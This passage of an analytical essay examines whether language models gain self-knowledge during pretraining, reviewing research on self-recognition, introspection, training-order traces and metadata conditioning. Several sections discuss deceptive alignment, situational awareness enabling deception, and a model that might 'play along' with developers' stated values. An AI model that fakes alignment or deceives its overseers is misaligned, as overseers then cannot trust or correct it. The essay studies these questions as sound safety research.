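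Model-written text is also common enough that a network can instead learn to predict it directly from examples. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 7% is 700 billion tokens. Even if models wrote 24% of pages and the text gave no hint of which ones, knowing which they were would reduce an ideal predictor's loss by at most 0.55 nats per page, or 0.00055 nats per token on a page of a thousand tokens.

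Model-written text can be easier to predict than human text even for a network that has seen hardly any of it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports an experiment in which three current models rewrote personal narratives, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was used to measure the perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of the originals and the rewrites. Perplexity averaged 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The corresponding reductions in loss are roughly 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 nats per token. GPT-2 predates all three models, so it cannot have learned their habits from its training data. The rewrites presumably used more conventional wording, which is easier for any predictor. Even if this reflects a similarity between language models, GPT-2 does not have to recognise that similarity to predict the rewrites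 better.

### Five models and one another's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a model responds differently to on-policy text, meaning text it produced itself. They used five post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, with 27 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as "What is dark matter?" and "How do I make a good cup of coffee?" They then passed every answer through every model and measured the entropy of each model's predictions at every token.

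All five models had their lowest entropy on their own answers. This can't be because one model's answers were easier to predict, since all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern also held when the researchers instructed every model to answer as a pirate or as a scientist. In a comparison of model sizes, the advantage was essentially absent at about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

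They looked at Llama-3.1-70B more closely, presenting the answers as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text with no chat format. The post-trained version had its lowest entropy on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap between its own answers and the others was widest in the assistant's turn. The base version, given the same texts, had nearly the same entropy whether Llama or one of the other four models had written the answer.

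This comparison closely resembles the situation in the essay. The Llama answers came from the base model's own post-trained version, which started from the same weights and is therefore more closely related to the base model than any author in its corpus could be. If resemblance alone made an author easier to predict, we might expect to see the effect here. A defender of the view could reply that post-training had changed the author too much, or that a corpus from before 2024 contained too little model-written text for the base model to learn the shortcut.

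Results from OLMo-3 32B partly answer both replies. The model's developers published a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, and Asvin G. and Lindsey compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own output with its entropy on the answers of the other five models. The base model showed essentially no difference, even though this time the test included its own text and its training corpus had included model-written text.

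The effect appeared with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), but only in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats, the model had higher entropy on its own text than on the others'. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. After that, the model's entropy was lower on its own text in every format. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap, most of all outside the assistant's turn.

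Asvin G. and Lindsey expected post-training to matter, because a network in pretraining is never exposed to the consequences of its own outputs. They were more surprised that supervised fine-tuning and DPO were enough, since neither trains the network on text it generates during training. So a network can learn to treat its own text differently without training on it. This removes one obstacle to the essay's argument, but the change still came after pretraining.

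### Surprise as a simpler signal

How could a network be more certain on its own text without recognising the author? One candidate is surprise, which is simply the network's loss on the token that has just arrived. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended single tokens to fixed contexts, choosing some that the model expected and some that it did not, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. With H for the entropy before the token, S for the token's surprise and ΔH for the change in entropy, they found approximately

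ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

If a were 0.2 and β were zero, a token with a surprise of 1 nat would lower a network's entropy from 2 nats to 1.8. The fitted value of a was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text and the post-trained model in a chat. But β was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token whose surprise equalled the model's entropy.

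The base model already becomes more confident when text matches its predictions. When the researchers had it generate text at a low temperature, its entropy drifted down, and at a high temperature it drifted up. They also pushed the post-trained model's internal activity towards patterns that normally accompany high surprise, and its entropy rose, so surprise seems to be part of the cause.

This is close to the rule in the temperature example, and it is probably useful throughout pretraining, because predictable text tends to stay predictable. It involves the network's own workings only in the thin sense that surprise is defined by the network's earlier predictions, and it applies to a memorised poem as much as to a chatbot's answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training might build on it in a cascade, in which training on assistant answers makes the model more confident in its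 assistant turns, so its own text there contains fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still. They leave open how much of the effect this explains, and whether the model also recognises its style or compares the text with what it had planned to write.

### Entropy is not loss

The experiments measured entropy, but the essay's argument is about loss. A network that gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats whichever comes next. Its loss is 0.11 nats if the first token comes next and 2.30 nats if the second does.

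When a network samples text from its own unadjusted probabilities, its expected loss on that text equals the entropy of its predictions. For another author's text, loss and entropy can differ. Base Llama might have had the same entropy on all five sets of answers and still have put more probability on the correct tokens in Llama's answers. The finding makes the shortcut less likely, because a predictor that had found a reliable way to predict an author would normally become more certain, but it does not rule the shortcut out.

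A first test could repeat the five-model comparison with base models, using loss as the measure. Lower loss on text from related models would not be enough to show that a model of itself helps the network predict, because two models trained on overlapping corpora will assign similar probabilities anyway. The experimenter would also have to disrupt whatever the network uses to represent itself, and see whether its loss rose on text from related models but not on text written by people.

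### Predicting oneself and predicting a relative

Besides resemblance, the essay's argument requires the network to have some access to its own workings that helps it predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite experiments from 2024 as evidence of such access. In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second one did, even when the second was generally stronger.

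This result supports the essay less than it appears to, because a network in pretraining resembles the second model, the one that did worse. Both learn to predict another model from records of its output, so neither has the advantage of being the author. Part of that advantage might carry over between closely related models, but the gain would then depend on how closely the network is related to the models whose text is in the corpus. The models in these experiments were also trained specifically to predict themselves, which does not happen in pretraining.

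Recognising model-written text is a separate skill, and it does not seem to depend on resemblance either. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each write a thousand short texts. They then asked every model to judge whether each of these texts, and each of a thousand human-written ones, came from a person or a machine. The eight models from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy, while the two oldest averaged 52.0%, barely better than guessing.

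None of the 15 models was most accurate on its own texts. Four were significantly more accurate on their own texts than on texts by models of the same generation, and three were significantly less accurate. The differences ranged from 5.9 percentage points better for MiMo V2.5 Pro to 8.2 points worse for DeepSeek-V3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models have no consistent advantage on their own texts, which contradicts a study of six models by Ji and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues also cite other work with mixed results, including a 2025 paper by Bai and colleagues on the "incapability" of AI self-recognition.

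The best current models are therefore very good at telling that a machine wrote something, which is enough for the alertness the essay predicts. But a model that recognizes another model's writing as readily as its own has probably learned what machine writing looks like in general, perhaps from the large amount of it on the web. All 15 models were also post-trained assistants answering a direct question, so the study doesn't show what a base model does with the same cues when it predicts the next word.

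One also cannot infer what affects a model's predictions from its answers about authorship. In a 2025 study that Asvin G. and Lindsey discuss, Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity was a poor guide to whether the post-trained Llama-3-8B would say that it had written a text. Instead, they found a direction in the network's internal activity that controlled the judgement. Pushing the activity either way along this direction changed the answer.

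Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar separation. They sometimes wrote the opening of a model's answer, for example by starting an answer about hockey when the question only asked the model to think of a sport, and then asked the model whether someone had pre-written the opening. The post-trained Llama could often tell. Its verdict depended on comparing the answer with an intention it had stored while processing the question, and replacing that intention could reverse the verdict. The model made this comparison only when it was about to give its verdict, and did not use its representations of surprise to do so.

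### Introspection before and after post-training

The essay cites experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a network's activity and ask whether the network notices, as evidence that networks can inspect themselves. It then argues that the model-written text on the web is a natural explanation for this ability. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions tests that inference.

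In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran the original experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's internal activity when it was asked to talk about a concept such as "bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and the released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The base models he tested often claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and none scored above zero after he subtracted these false alarms.

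In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma3-27B, an open model, reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that didn't, so its answers carried no information about its state. The post-trained version detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms.

The base and supervised fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The checkpoint after DPO could, and reported an injection 9.8 percentage points more often when there was one. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did not produce this ability, and neither did DPO with shuffled preference labels, but applying DPO directly to the base model did. The ability depended on the contrast between better and worse answers, which ordinary next-token prediction lacks.

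This counts against the claim that predicting other models' text taught networks to introspect, but only for one narrow form of introspection. Pretraining does little to make a base model answer questions about itself truthfully, and the model might use information about its internal state when predicting without being able to report it. Injecting a concept also puts the network in a condition that never occurs in training. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection to a particular circuit in the post-trained model and found that the base model lacked it.

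The ability took little training to produce. After one pass over 5,000 preference pairs, the fine-tuned OLMo checkpoint had a detection rate 14.4 points above its false-alarm rate. Perhaps pretraining had already built most of the components of this ability, which a network could have learned because they help it predict text of any kind.

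## The view that self-knowledge earns nothing in pretraining and comes from elsewhere

The proposals so far each name some tokens that a network would predict better if it knew what it was. The opposing view is that pretraining rewards better prediction of those tokens too little for the network to develop that knowledge. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) took a moderate form of this view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which asks whether people could safely use very capable text predictors. They worried about deceptive alignment, which requires situational awareness, but expected a model trained only to predict to acquire that awareness late. They called the incentive to acquire it "only minimally relevant to performance" on the pretraining objective.

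They still predicted that the period without awareness would end, because understanding how one fits into the world helps prediction and would eventually be the most efficient improvement left for gradient descent to make. If networks learn pieces of knowledge roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction, as Michaud and colleagues supposed, self-knowledge would come late because so much other knowledge improves prediction more.

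The paper usually cited for this view also lists, in a footnote to the same passage, ways in which awareness might help. A network could model how people curated its data, introspect on its own structure to predict other AIs and machine-learning papers, predict what AI companies will do from an understanding of how their AIs work, and predict its own output if any appears in training.

A language model might use its own success rate at three-digit multiplication to predict the rate that a machine-learning paper reports for another model. But it would have to estimate its own rate in a single pass through its layers, and the paper's figure describes an older model with different weaknesses. If introspection still raised the probability of the right figure from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss on that figure would fall by 0.69 nats. With one such figure in every million tokens, the average loss would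 fall by 0.0000007 nats.

To predict what an AI company will do next, a network needs to know about AI, the company and its rivals, all of which a journalist can know without being a language model. Predicting the network's own output is hardly part of pretraining. The footnote's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further using people's judgements of its outputs.

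### Predictions without consequences

In pretraining, the network's predictions don't affect what it reads next. If it gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for" and the corpus continues with "the", the next context contains "the". In reinforcement learning, the network's own tokens go into the context and it then receives a score, so what the network is and how people will judge it can matter a great deal.

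Hubinger and colleagues apply this point to self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose people train a model on old share prices and news, ask it for the price of a share in a year's time, and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, it could cause the sell-off that makes the prediction true. Training gave the model no incentive to take this influence into account, because its predictions never affected the training data. But training gave it no incentive to ignore the influence either, because the data contained no cases where its predictions should have had an effect and didn't. Whether the model takes its influence into account therefore depends on how it generalises.

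The lack of interaction removes one large use for self-knowledge, which is choosing outputs for their effects. Self-knowledge could still help in ways that involve only reading, such as recognising a related model's style. A network can also learn about causes without interacting, just as one that has only read about dropped glasses still predicts that they break.

Self-knowledge can carry information about the world without lowering the training loss. A network that knows it exists, and whose corpus ends in 2024, can infer that somebody had the money and chips to train it after that date. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model asked to predict events after its cut-off might use this inference and keep producing forecasts in which it comes to exist. But the corpus has no text from after the cut-off, so the inference could not have lowered the loss on any training token.

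DavidW, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who argued in 2023 that deceptive alignment is unlikely, added that a network has no obvious way to know that a loss function exists. The loss is not in the input, and training calculates it only after the network has finished computing. This claim is slightly too strong, because a network can compare the next token with its earlier prediction once that token arrives, and the experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that base models respond to their own surprise. But responding to surprise falls far short of knowing that someone is adjusting the network's weights because of it.

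### No cue in the text

DavidW's main argument is that most web text, such as a match report or a recipe, contains nothing from which a network could work out that it is a machine-learning model. A prompt in post-training may describe the network's situation outright.

Text about language models describes its subject, and text written by them carries traces of its author, but neither identifies the model being trained on it. So pointing out that the web now has plenty of both doesn't answer this view.

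In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a footnote telling whoever was trying to predict its next token that they were a language model in training at OpenAI, on a certain server. He had invented the details, and pointed out that the reader might be in training at Google instead. He was unsure what any given model should conclude from such a sentence, even if it appeared in the corpus.

The difficulty goes beyond the invented details. "You are a language model in training" is true of every network that trains on the sentence, but false of a person who reads it and of the finished model when a user pastes it into a chat. A network can use the sentence only if it already knows which of these readers it is, which is what the sentence was supposed to teach it. Training rewards the network for predicting the footnote's words, and it can do that by treating them as something a philosopher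 would write.

Carlsmith was unsure whether next-token prediction would give a model much of a self-concept, but he expected assistants that act for users to acquire one by default, since they need information about the time, the user and their own abilities. He was also wary of dismissing "I am GPT-4" as a memorised reply if a model integrates the claim smoothly with the rest of its output.

DavidW also argued that deception could not supply the missing incentive for awareness. In a simplified version of the argument, let s measure a model's awareness and g how far into the future its goals reach. Suppose deception improves training performance by sg, so it helps only if the model has both. The gradient with respect to s is then g, and the gradient with respect to g is s. If both start at zero, training increases neither. But if awareness also improves prediction directly, by a small amount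 cs, the gradient with respect to s becomes c + g, which is positive from the start. The argument therefore rules out one way awareness could arise, but the main question is still whether c is greater than zero. DavidW concluded that the awareness needed for deception is unlikely to emerge quickly, not that it is unlikely to emerge at all.

### Pfau's objection

Hubinger and his coauthors also published their work as seven posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where he writes as evhub. In a comment on the fourth post (evhub, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), Pfau asked why awareness should matter so little in pretraining. Besides the point about ever stricter data cleaning, he objected that the claim seemed to conflict with the authors' own worry about anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists and makes the observations one does.

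That worry rests on the idea that a predictor has to model both the world and how the world produces the data it sees. Hubinger and colleagues call the second part the model's "camera". For a language model, the camera is the whole route from events to web pages to a filtered and tokenised corpus. The simplest way to model the camera may be to consider every data stream in the world that could be producing the model's input, and to weight each by its plausibility. Some of those streams could be simulations. If the model assigned a high probability to a hostile future AI running many simulated copies of it, it might predict that this AI is about to alter the world, which would give the AI influence over its predictions.

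A model that tries to work out which of the world's data streams is its own faces a self-locating question. It is odd to hold that self-locating knowledge barely helps with prediction while fearing that a predictor will reason this way.

Hubinger answered that he thought awareness was relevant in pretraining, but less so than in reinforcement learning and other settings where the model acts directly in the world. He quoted the footnote in support. He added that when a model comes to understand its training process matters a lot for deceptive alignment. His reply clarifies what the authors meant but does not resolve the clash.

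The clash is smaller if we separate knowing about the camera, meaning how the data was collected, from the model's knowledge of itself. Hubinger and colleagues themselves remark that a camera is just another fact about the world, since somebody did collect the data in a particular way. A network could know that its text comes from a filtered web crawl without knowing that it is a network. The anthropic worry concerns what a far more capable model would do when its input is compatible with several cameras, especially when a user's prompt describes something very unlikely. How a model generalises to such a case is a separate question from whether pretraining ever rewarded it for knowing what it is.

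### A world model that includes the model

Self-knowledge could instead be a by-product of pretraining, if including it makes a network's model of the world simpler. In support of this idea, Berglund and colleagues point out that the network's documents come mostly from online sources based in the United States in the 2020s, yet the network has learned that people have used language in many other places and for a very long time. The documents are a bizarre sample of human language, but "I am a language model" would explain them, because they make sense as the training data of a certain kind of language model.

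Pretraining documents would give a model overwhelming evidence that they come from a web crawl. Suppose that a random piece of human language has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being American web text from the 2020s, while a document from a recent web crawl has a 30% chance. Each such document favours the crawl by 300 to 1, and five independent ones favour it by about 2.4 trillion to 1. But a search engine's index or a linguist's archive would contain the same documents, so they are not evidence of who is reading them. Signs of preparation for training, such as Olmo 3's millions of multiple-choice questions, could support the inference that somebody assembled the text to train a language model, but the reader would still have to infer that it is that model.

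It is also unclear where a network would do this reasoning, since it processes one stretch of text at a time, not the whole corpus. Its weights hold the skew as a set of expectations, such as a high probability of English at the start of a document. The network needs these expectations anyway, and it could not derive them from the fact that it is a language model, because that fact does not determine how much of a corpus is in English. The fact would therefore add to what the weights already hold and replace very little of it.

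The comparison with physics would hold if the network had learned a general rule like "networks in training read text like this", since excluding itself would then complicate the rule. DavidW quotes a critic with a similar idea, that a model might learn how similar models work because this is useful for some practical task, and then generalise: "I am a model of a similar type, maybe I work like this too". Neither step requires the model to lower its loss by reasoning about its own training. However, the critic does not explain how the model acquired the self-locating premise, "I am a model of a similar type".

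Another critic held that GPT-3 probably had the relevant awareness already, because its picture of the world included gradient descent. DavidW agreed that GPT-3 had the concepts but thought it would probably need further training to apply them to itself. DavidW is right under the definition used by Berglund and colleagues, because a network can understand gradient descent without knowing that it was itself trained that way.

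Berglund and colleagues mention one more source of pressure. A corpus may contain transcripts of people testing how much earlier models understand about themselves, as well as tests designed to tell people from machines. Predicting this text does produce a gradient signal, and a network that learned from it would pick up subtle markers of different kinds of writer. Questions about the network itself are unlike anything in its corpus, but they may be so entangled with the questions in those transcripts and tests that it would answer them correctly too. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is a hope about generalisation.

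If self-knowledge does arise in this way, it may do so gradually. In the talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compares it to arithmetic. Small language models memorised particular sums, while larger ones seem to do something closer to following a procedure. She expects situational awareness to develop similarly, with no sharp line before which a model has none at all.

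### Text that names its own author

Some of GPT-3's output seems to fit the by-product account. According to the essay *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, about the pseudonymous researcher Janus, GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence and then correctly wrote, "This is an example of text produced by a transformer language model". The essay attributes this to GPT-3's corpus, which included web discussions where people quoted its predecessor, GPT-2, getting stuck in the same way. Much of the endlessly repeating text in the corpus came from these discussions, so GPT-3 continued its own loop with the sort of remark that followed the quoted loops.

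The habit lowers the loss without any self-knowledge, because the network only has to learn which kind of document contains loops. Suppose that 20% of long loops in the corpus are followed by a remark about language models. A network that assigned such a remark a probability of 1% would reduce its expected loss at that point by 0.43 nats by learning the true figure.

One of the essay's examples supports this reading. In it, GPT-3's text breaks down into a column of "and"s, then continues with a sentence about an essay on how to use GPT-2. GPT-3 had recognised a kind of document and named the usual subject of such documents, which was a different model.

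Still, the first remark was not true by sheer luck, because GPT-3 had learned that language models are prone to loops, and its text looped because it was a language model. Perry also had good evidence about the shopper with the torn sack before he thought to check his own cart, but it is hard to say what checking the cart would be for GPT-3. Its probabilities depend only on the context, so it would respond the same way if a person had typed the loop. To show more than recognition of a genre, it would have to do something like name GPT-3 when the wording was typical of GPT-3, but it could not have learned what that wording was from a corpus compiled before GPT-3 existed.

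Janus's other examples seem to work similarly. In a story set in the Victorian era, GPT-3 has a character take out a mobile phone. It then has to continue the text as though a person had written it, and a dream or a simulation is a reasonable guess at why a person would write such a thing. Soon the characters are discussing whether their world is real. The most striking example is a Harry Potter story about a magical book whose characters are aware only on its pages. Janus used a tool to choose among many continuations at each point in this story, and the essay quotes the best parts of the result, so it provides little evidence of how often GPT-3 would write such a passage unaided.

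These episodes also depend on the network reading its own mistakes, which does not happen in pretraining. When generating text, a network may write the wrong prime factors of a number and then be able to detect the error, because checking factors is easier than finding them. Few human authors would have made that error, so "a machine wrote this" becomes a better explanation of the text.

A predictor could discuss its own situation sensibly and at length without having self-knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues note that one could describe a model's situation in the prompt and ask what a person would do in response. The imagined person would have to be situationally aware, but the model would not.

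### An "I" from post-training

In the remaining account, a model learns facts about language models in pretraining and learns in post-training that it is one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made this division unusually explicit in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between the two. They trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of that behaviour.

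In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a commenter argued that the order of training matters a lot. If a model reads about the spec before it has any concept of itself, the easiest generalisation later is that it is the AI the spec describes. A model that already knows its situation might instead conclude that its developers now want it to display certain traits and that it should play along. One of the researchers replied that in their default order Llama "doesn't know it is llama" when it reads the documents, because instruction tuning (training on examples of following requests) comes later. The researcher acknowledged that a capable enough model might eventually work out that some of the documents were synthetic.

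One of their experiments shows the effect of such a sequence. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents that attributed the same tastes in cheese to different values. One copy's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the other's gave a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those tastes, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Fine-tuning seems to have led each copy to apply to itself what it had already read.

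Fine-tuning could have brought out either set of values whether or not the base models had self-knowledge when they read the documents, so the result does not show that they lacked it. In the discussion, the researcher treated the point as agreed. Another participant proposed testing for awareness throughout pretraining and introducing the spec before any sign of awareness appeared.

Alignment pretraining applies the same idea to the corpus itself. The forum entry *Alignment Pretraining* describes it as filtering and adding to pretraining data, especially data that discusses misaligned AI. One hypothesis in the entry is that portrayals of AI in the corpus act as a prior for the model's later picture of itself, and that post-training does not completely erase this prior's influence.

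In a 2026 discussion of the method's risks, one participant did not expect situational awareness to emerge in pretraining by default, even in models much more capable than current ones. Another agreed, arguing that a base model has no privileged personality. It can continue a text as a physicist, an angry forum user or a chatbot, and none of these characters is the model's own. Once post-training makes one character dominant, that character can reason about its training using whatever the model learned in pretraining, which may include different internal representations of real and synthetic documents.

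On this account, even if post-training is too short to teach a model much, it could still teach the model what it is. If a network already represents a million kinds of thing, singling out one of them as "what I am" takes only about 20 bits. A few conversations in which the assistant says that it is a language model could carry that much information. The network could then apply everything else it has learned about language models, although the bit count does not show that it would.

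The argument from personality is convincing about characters. Without a settled character, no speaker in the text can say "I am Llama" and have it count as the model's own statement. But the proposals about curation and model-written text concern the predictor that produces all the characters. If a base model used a fact about itself to predict the next word of a weather forecast, it would have the relevant kind of self-locating knowledge, regardless of whose voice the forecast was in. The lack of a privileged personality therefore doesn't show that pretraining builds no self-knowledge, but it does make a base model's answer to "What are you?" weak evidence either way, because the answer may belong to whichever character the prompt suggests.

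## What networks store and use about their own training

A base model's internal activity and its loss are better evidence than its answers about itself. Researchers have found that networks contain several types of information related to how they were trained. Some of this information clearly lowers the loss, but some is present without any sign that the network uses it.

### A trace of training order

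In Pfau's story about deduplication, a network's weights record that it was previously trained on a passage. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for a record of when a network learned something. They took 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented alias, such as a random string of letters, so that nothing from pretraining could reveal the answer. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about each group in turn, with five passes over each. Then they asked the fine-tuned model a question in a form it had not trained on, such as what an alias means, and recorded its internal activity just before the answer.

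In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activity for the six groups lay along a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the activity as input) could tell the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it was not fitted on. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. Training the model again on an old group moved that group to the recent end of the line. Groups the model had not yet trained on lay at the other end.

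The network's confidence does not seem to explain the result. When Krasheninnikov and his coauthors matched the early and late groups on 13 measures of the network's activity and output, including entropy, the probes did about as well as before at most positions in the question.

The network itself can also access this information. The researchers fine-tuned a model on two groups, one after the other, then trained it to answer "A" or "B" when asked which stage an alias came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases held out from the question-answering training.

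None of this shows that the trace lowered the loss, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot claim that models use it in ordinary operation. They do describe a corpus in which it would help. If a network trained on news in date order had to complete "The prime minister," with a name, its best guess would be the name it had learned most recently. But developers usually shuffle their corpora, and then when a network learned a name has nothing to do with who holds office. The line also pointed in roughly the same direction in four fine-tuning runs on different data, which suggests that it already existed in the pretrained model. If so, it probably arose during training in which it had little or no use.

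The signal's persistence also suggests that it is a by-product of training. After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, so telling the groups apart had no benefit. The probe's accuracy fell only to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that nothing in gradient descent pushes the model to remove a distinction that does no harm.

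The trace is much weaker for individual training examples, which are what deduplication concerns. In another experiment, every person appeared in both of two stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they did no better than chance. A yes-or-no verdict that is right 90% of the time removes 0.37 of the 0.69 nats of uncertainty about an even choice, while one that is right 60% of the time removes only 0.02. Pfau's network needs to detect whether a passage appeared in training, not when, which may be easier. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect a precise memory of single passages.

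### Documents that come round in a cycle

*Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that a regularity in the training order lowered the loss. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next, and repeated the sequence five times. The loss on the first article fell while the model trained on it, then rose as training on other articles overwrote what it had learned. On the second round, this loss peaked around the sixtieth article and then fell, even though the model was still training on other articles. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When the researchers shuffled the other articles on every round, the recovery disappeared.

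They also measured the model's loss on each article just before training on it. Over rounds two to five, Pythia-1B's average loss was 1.03 nats per token with the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. Loss was lower with the fixed order at all four model sizes they compared, by between 0.25 and 0.48 nats per token.

Most of the gain must have come from the network having forgotten less of the articles' text, because learning which article came next could explain only a small part of it. A predictor that remembered all 100 articles perfectly could save at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per article by learning which one came next. That is 0.009 nats per token for an article of 512 tokens. Pythia-1B saved about 246 nats on an article of that length.

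Yang and his coauthors explain the recovery with a toy model. Each document i is a point x_i, a slowly changing matrix P maps it to a position Px_i, and a fast-changing vector w has to match that position. In the simplest version, the loss on document i is

½‖Px_i − w‖²

When training reaches document i, w is still at the previous document's position. The gradient step on P therefore moves document i's position towards the previous document's, and then w moves to the new position. After several rounds, documents that are neighbours in the sequence have neighbouring positions, and the positions form a ring. As w moves round the ring, it approaches the first document's position, so the loss on that document falls before training returns to it.

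Each step in this process lowers the loss on the current document only. No part of the process stores the sequence as a fact or consults it. Measurements on real networks fit this account. The weights followed a spiral that made one turn per round, and training on one article helped with the previous article nearly as much as with the next. A forecast of the next article would help only with the next one.

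The effect also appeared, more weakly, in language models that started from random weights, and in image classifiers. Image classifiers are not trained on descriptions of training, so the effect in them cannot come from using such descriptions.

The experiments differed greatly from pretraining. The researchers trained for repeated steps on one short document at a time, in cycles of at most 200 documents. With a single step per document, they found only slight anticipation, and only at a higher learning rate. They also acknowledge that the toy model does not explain why language models show the effect more strongly than other networks.

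Direct replications are hard to find. The nearest later theory is in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), which studies linear models that learn one task after another. Earlier work had shown that returning to the same tasks limits forgetting, whether they come in a cycle or at random. The paper proves that if one set of weights could solve every task, training in random order makes the expected forgetting shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows, even if no task is repeated. This helps explain why training on other material need not erase what a network has learned, but it does not predict a recovery timed to a document's return.

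### What it is worth to know a text's source

Giving a network information about its corpus is a more direct way to measure how much that information helps. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, then omitted it for the last 10%. They computed the loss only on the text. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten question-answering tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

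However, the model trained with domain labels predicted held-out text no better than the ordinary model (perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2). Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same test score, so the model did not need to know what Wikipedia was, as long as the label showed which documents belonged together.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a similar pattern in a controlled setting. They generated strings from artificial grammars with five levels, each with two possible sets of rules, which makes 32 combinations. They trained some models with labels for the rules in front of half the strings. These models predicted better when the label was present at test time, but when it was absent they did no better on average than models trained without labels.

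The labels also made models worse at working out the grammar from a little text. After a prompt of five tokens, models trained without labels completed the string grammatically 81% of the time, and models trained with full labels never did. With prompts of 25 tokens, the two did about equally well. Ordinary pretraining supplies no labels, so it rewards a network for learning to infer the source from the first few words. This is one reason to doubt that knowledge about the corpus would add much.

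Experiments on real text give similar results. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models from scratch on news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. Someone completing "The school year starts in" does better knowing whether the article is American or Australian. Perplexity on the article text alone was lowest for models that had this information in both training and testing. Models that had it at only one stage scored between these and models that never had it, and having it at test time seemed to matter more.

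The more a label reveals about a text, the more it can lower the loss. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested full web addresses, quality scores, and labels for topic and format on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Only the addresses made training perplexity fall faster. Topic and format had 576 possible combinations, so knowing the right one could save an ideal predictor at most ln 576, or 6.4 nats, per page. On a page of a thousand tokens, that is 0.006 nats per token, which would hardly show on a training curve. A full address can reveal much more. If an address ending in "how-to-repot-an-orchid" raises the probability of "orchid" in the opening sentence from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, it saves 6.9 nats on that word alone.

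Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, also attribute the faster fall in loss to copying words from the address. The evidence is slightly muddled, because they report almost the same loss curve when they supplied only "https://", which contains nothing to copy. Finely graded quality scores improved results on later tests, but the researchers found no clear relation between those improvements and the training loss. Putting the same five new tokens in front of every document produced part of the improvement, even though those tokens carried no information about any document. The reduction in training data therefore doesn't measure the value of knowing where a text came from.

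Developers have nevertheless adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active weights, describes putting each training example's content type, language, domain and source before its text to make the next token easier to predict.

In all these experiments, the useful label varied from document to document and was in the context. The label "This text is in corpus D" is the same for every document in the corpus and is not in the context, so storing it would help a network less than seeing the source of each page helped these networks.

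### Knowing when recall will fail

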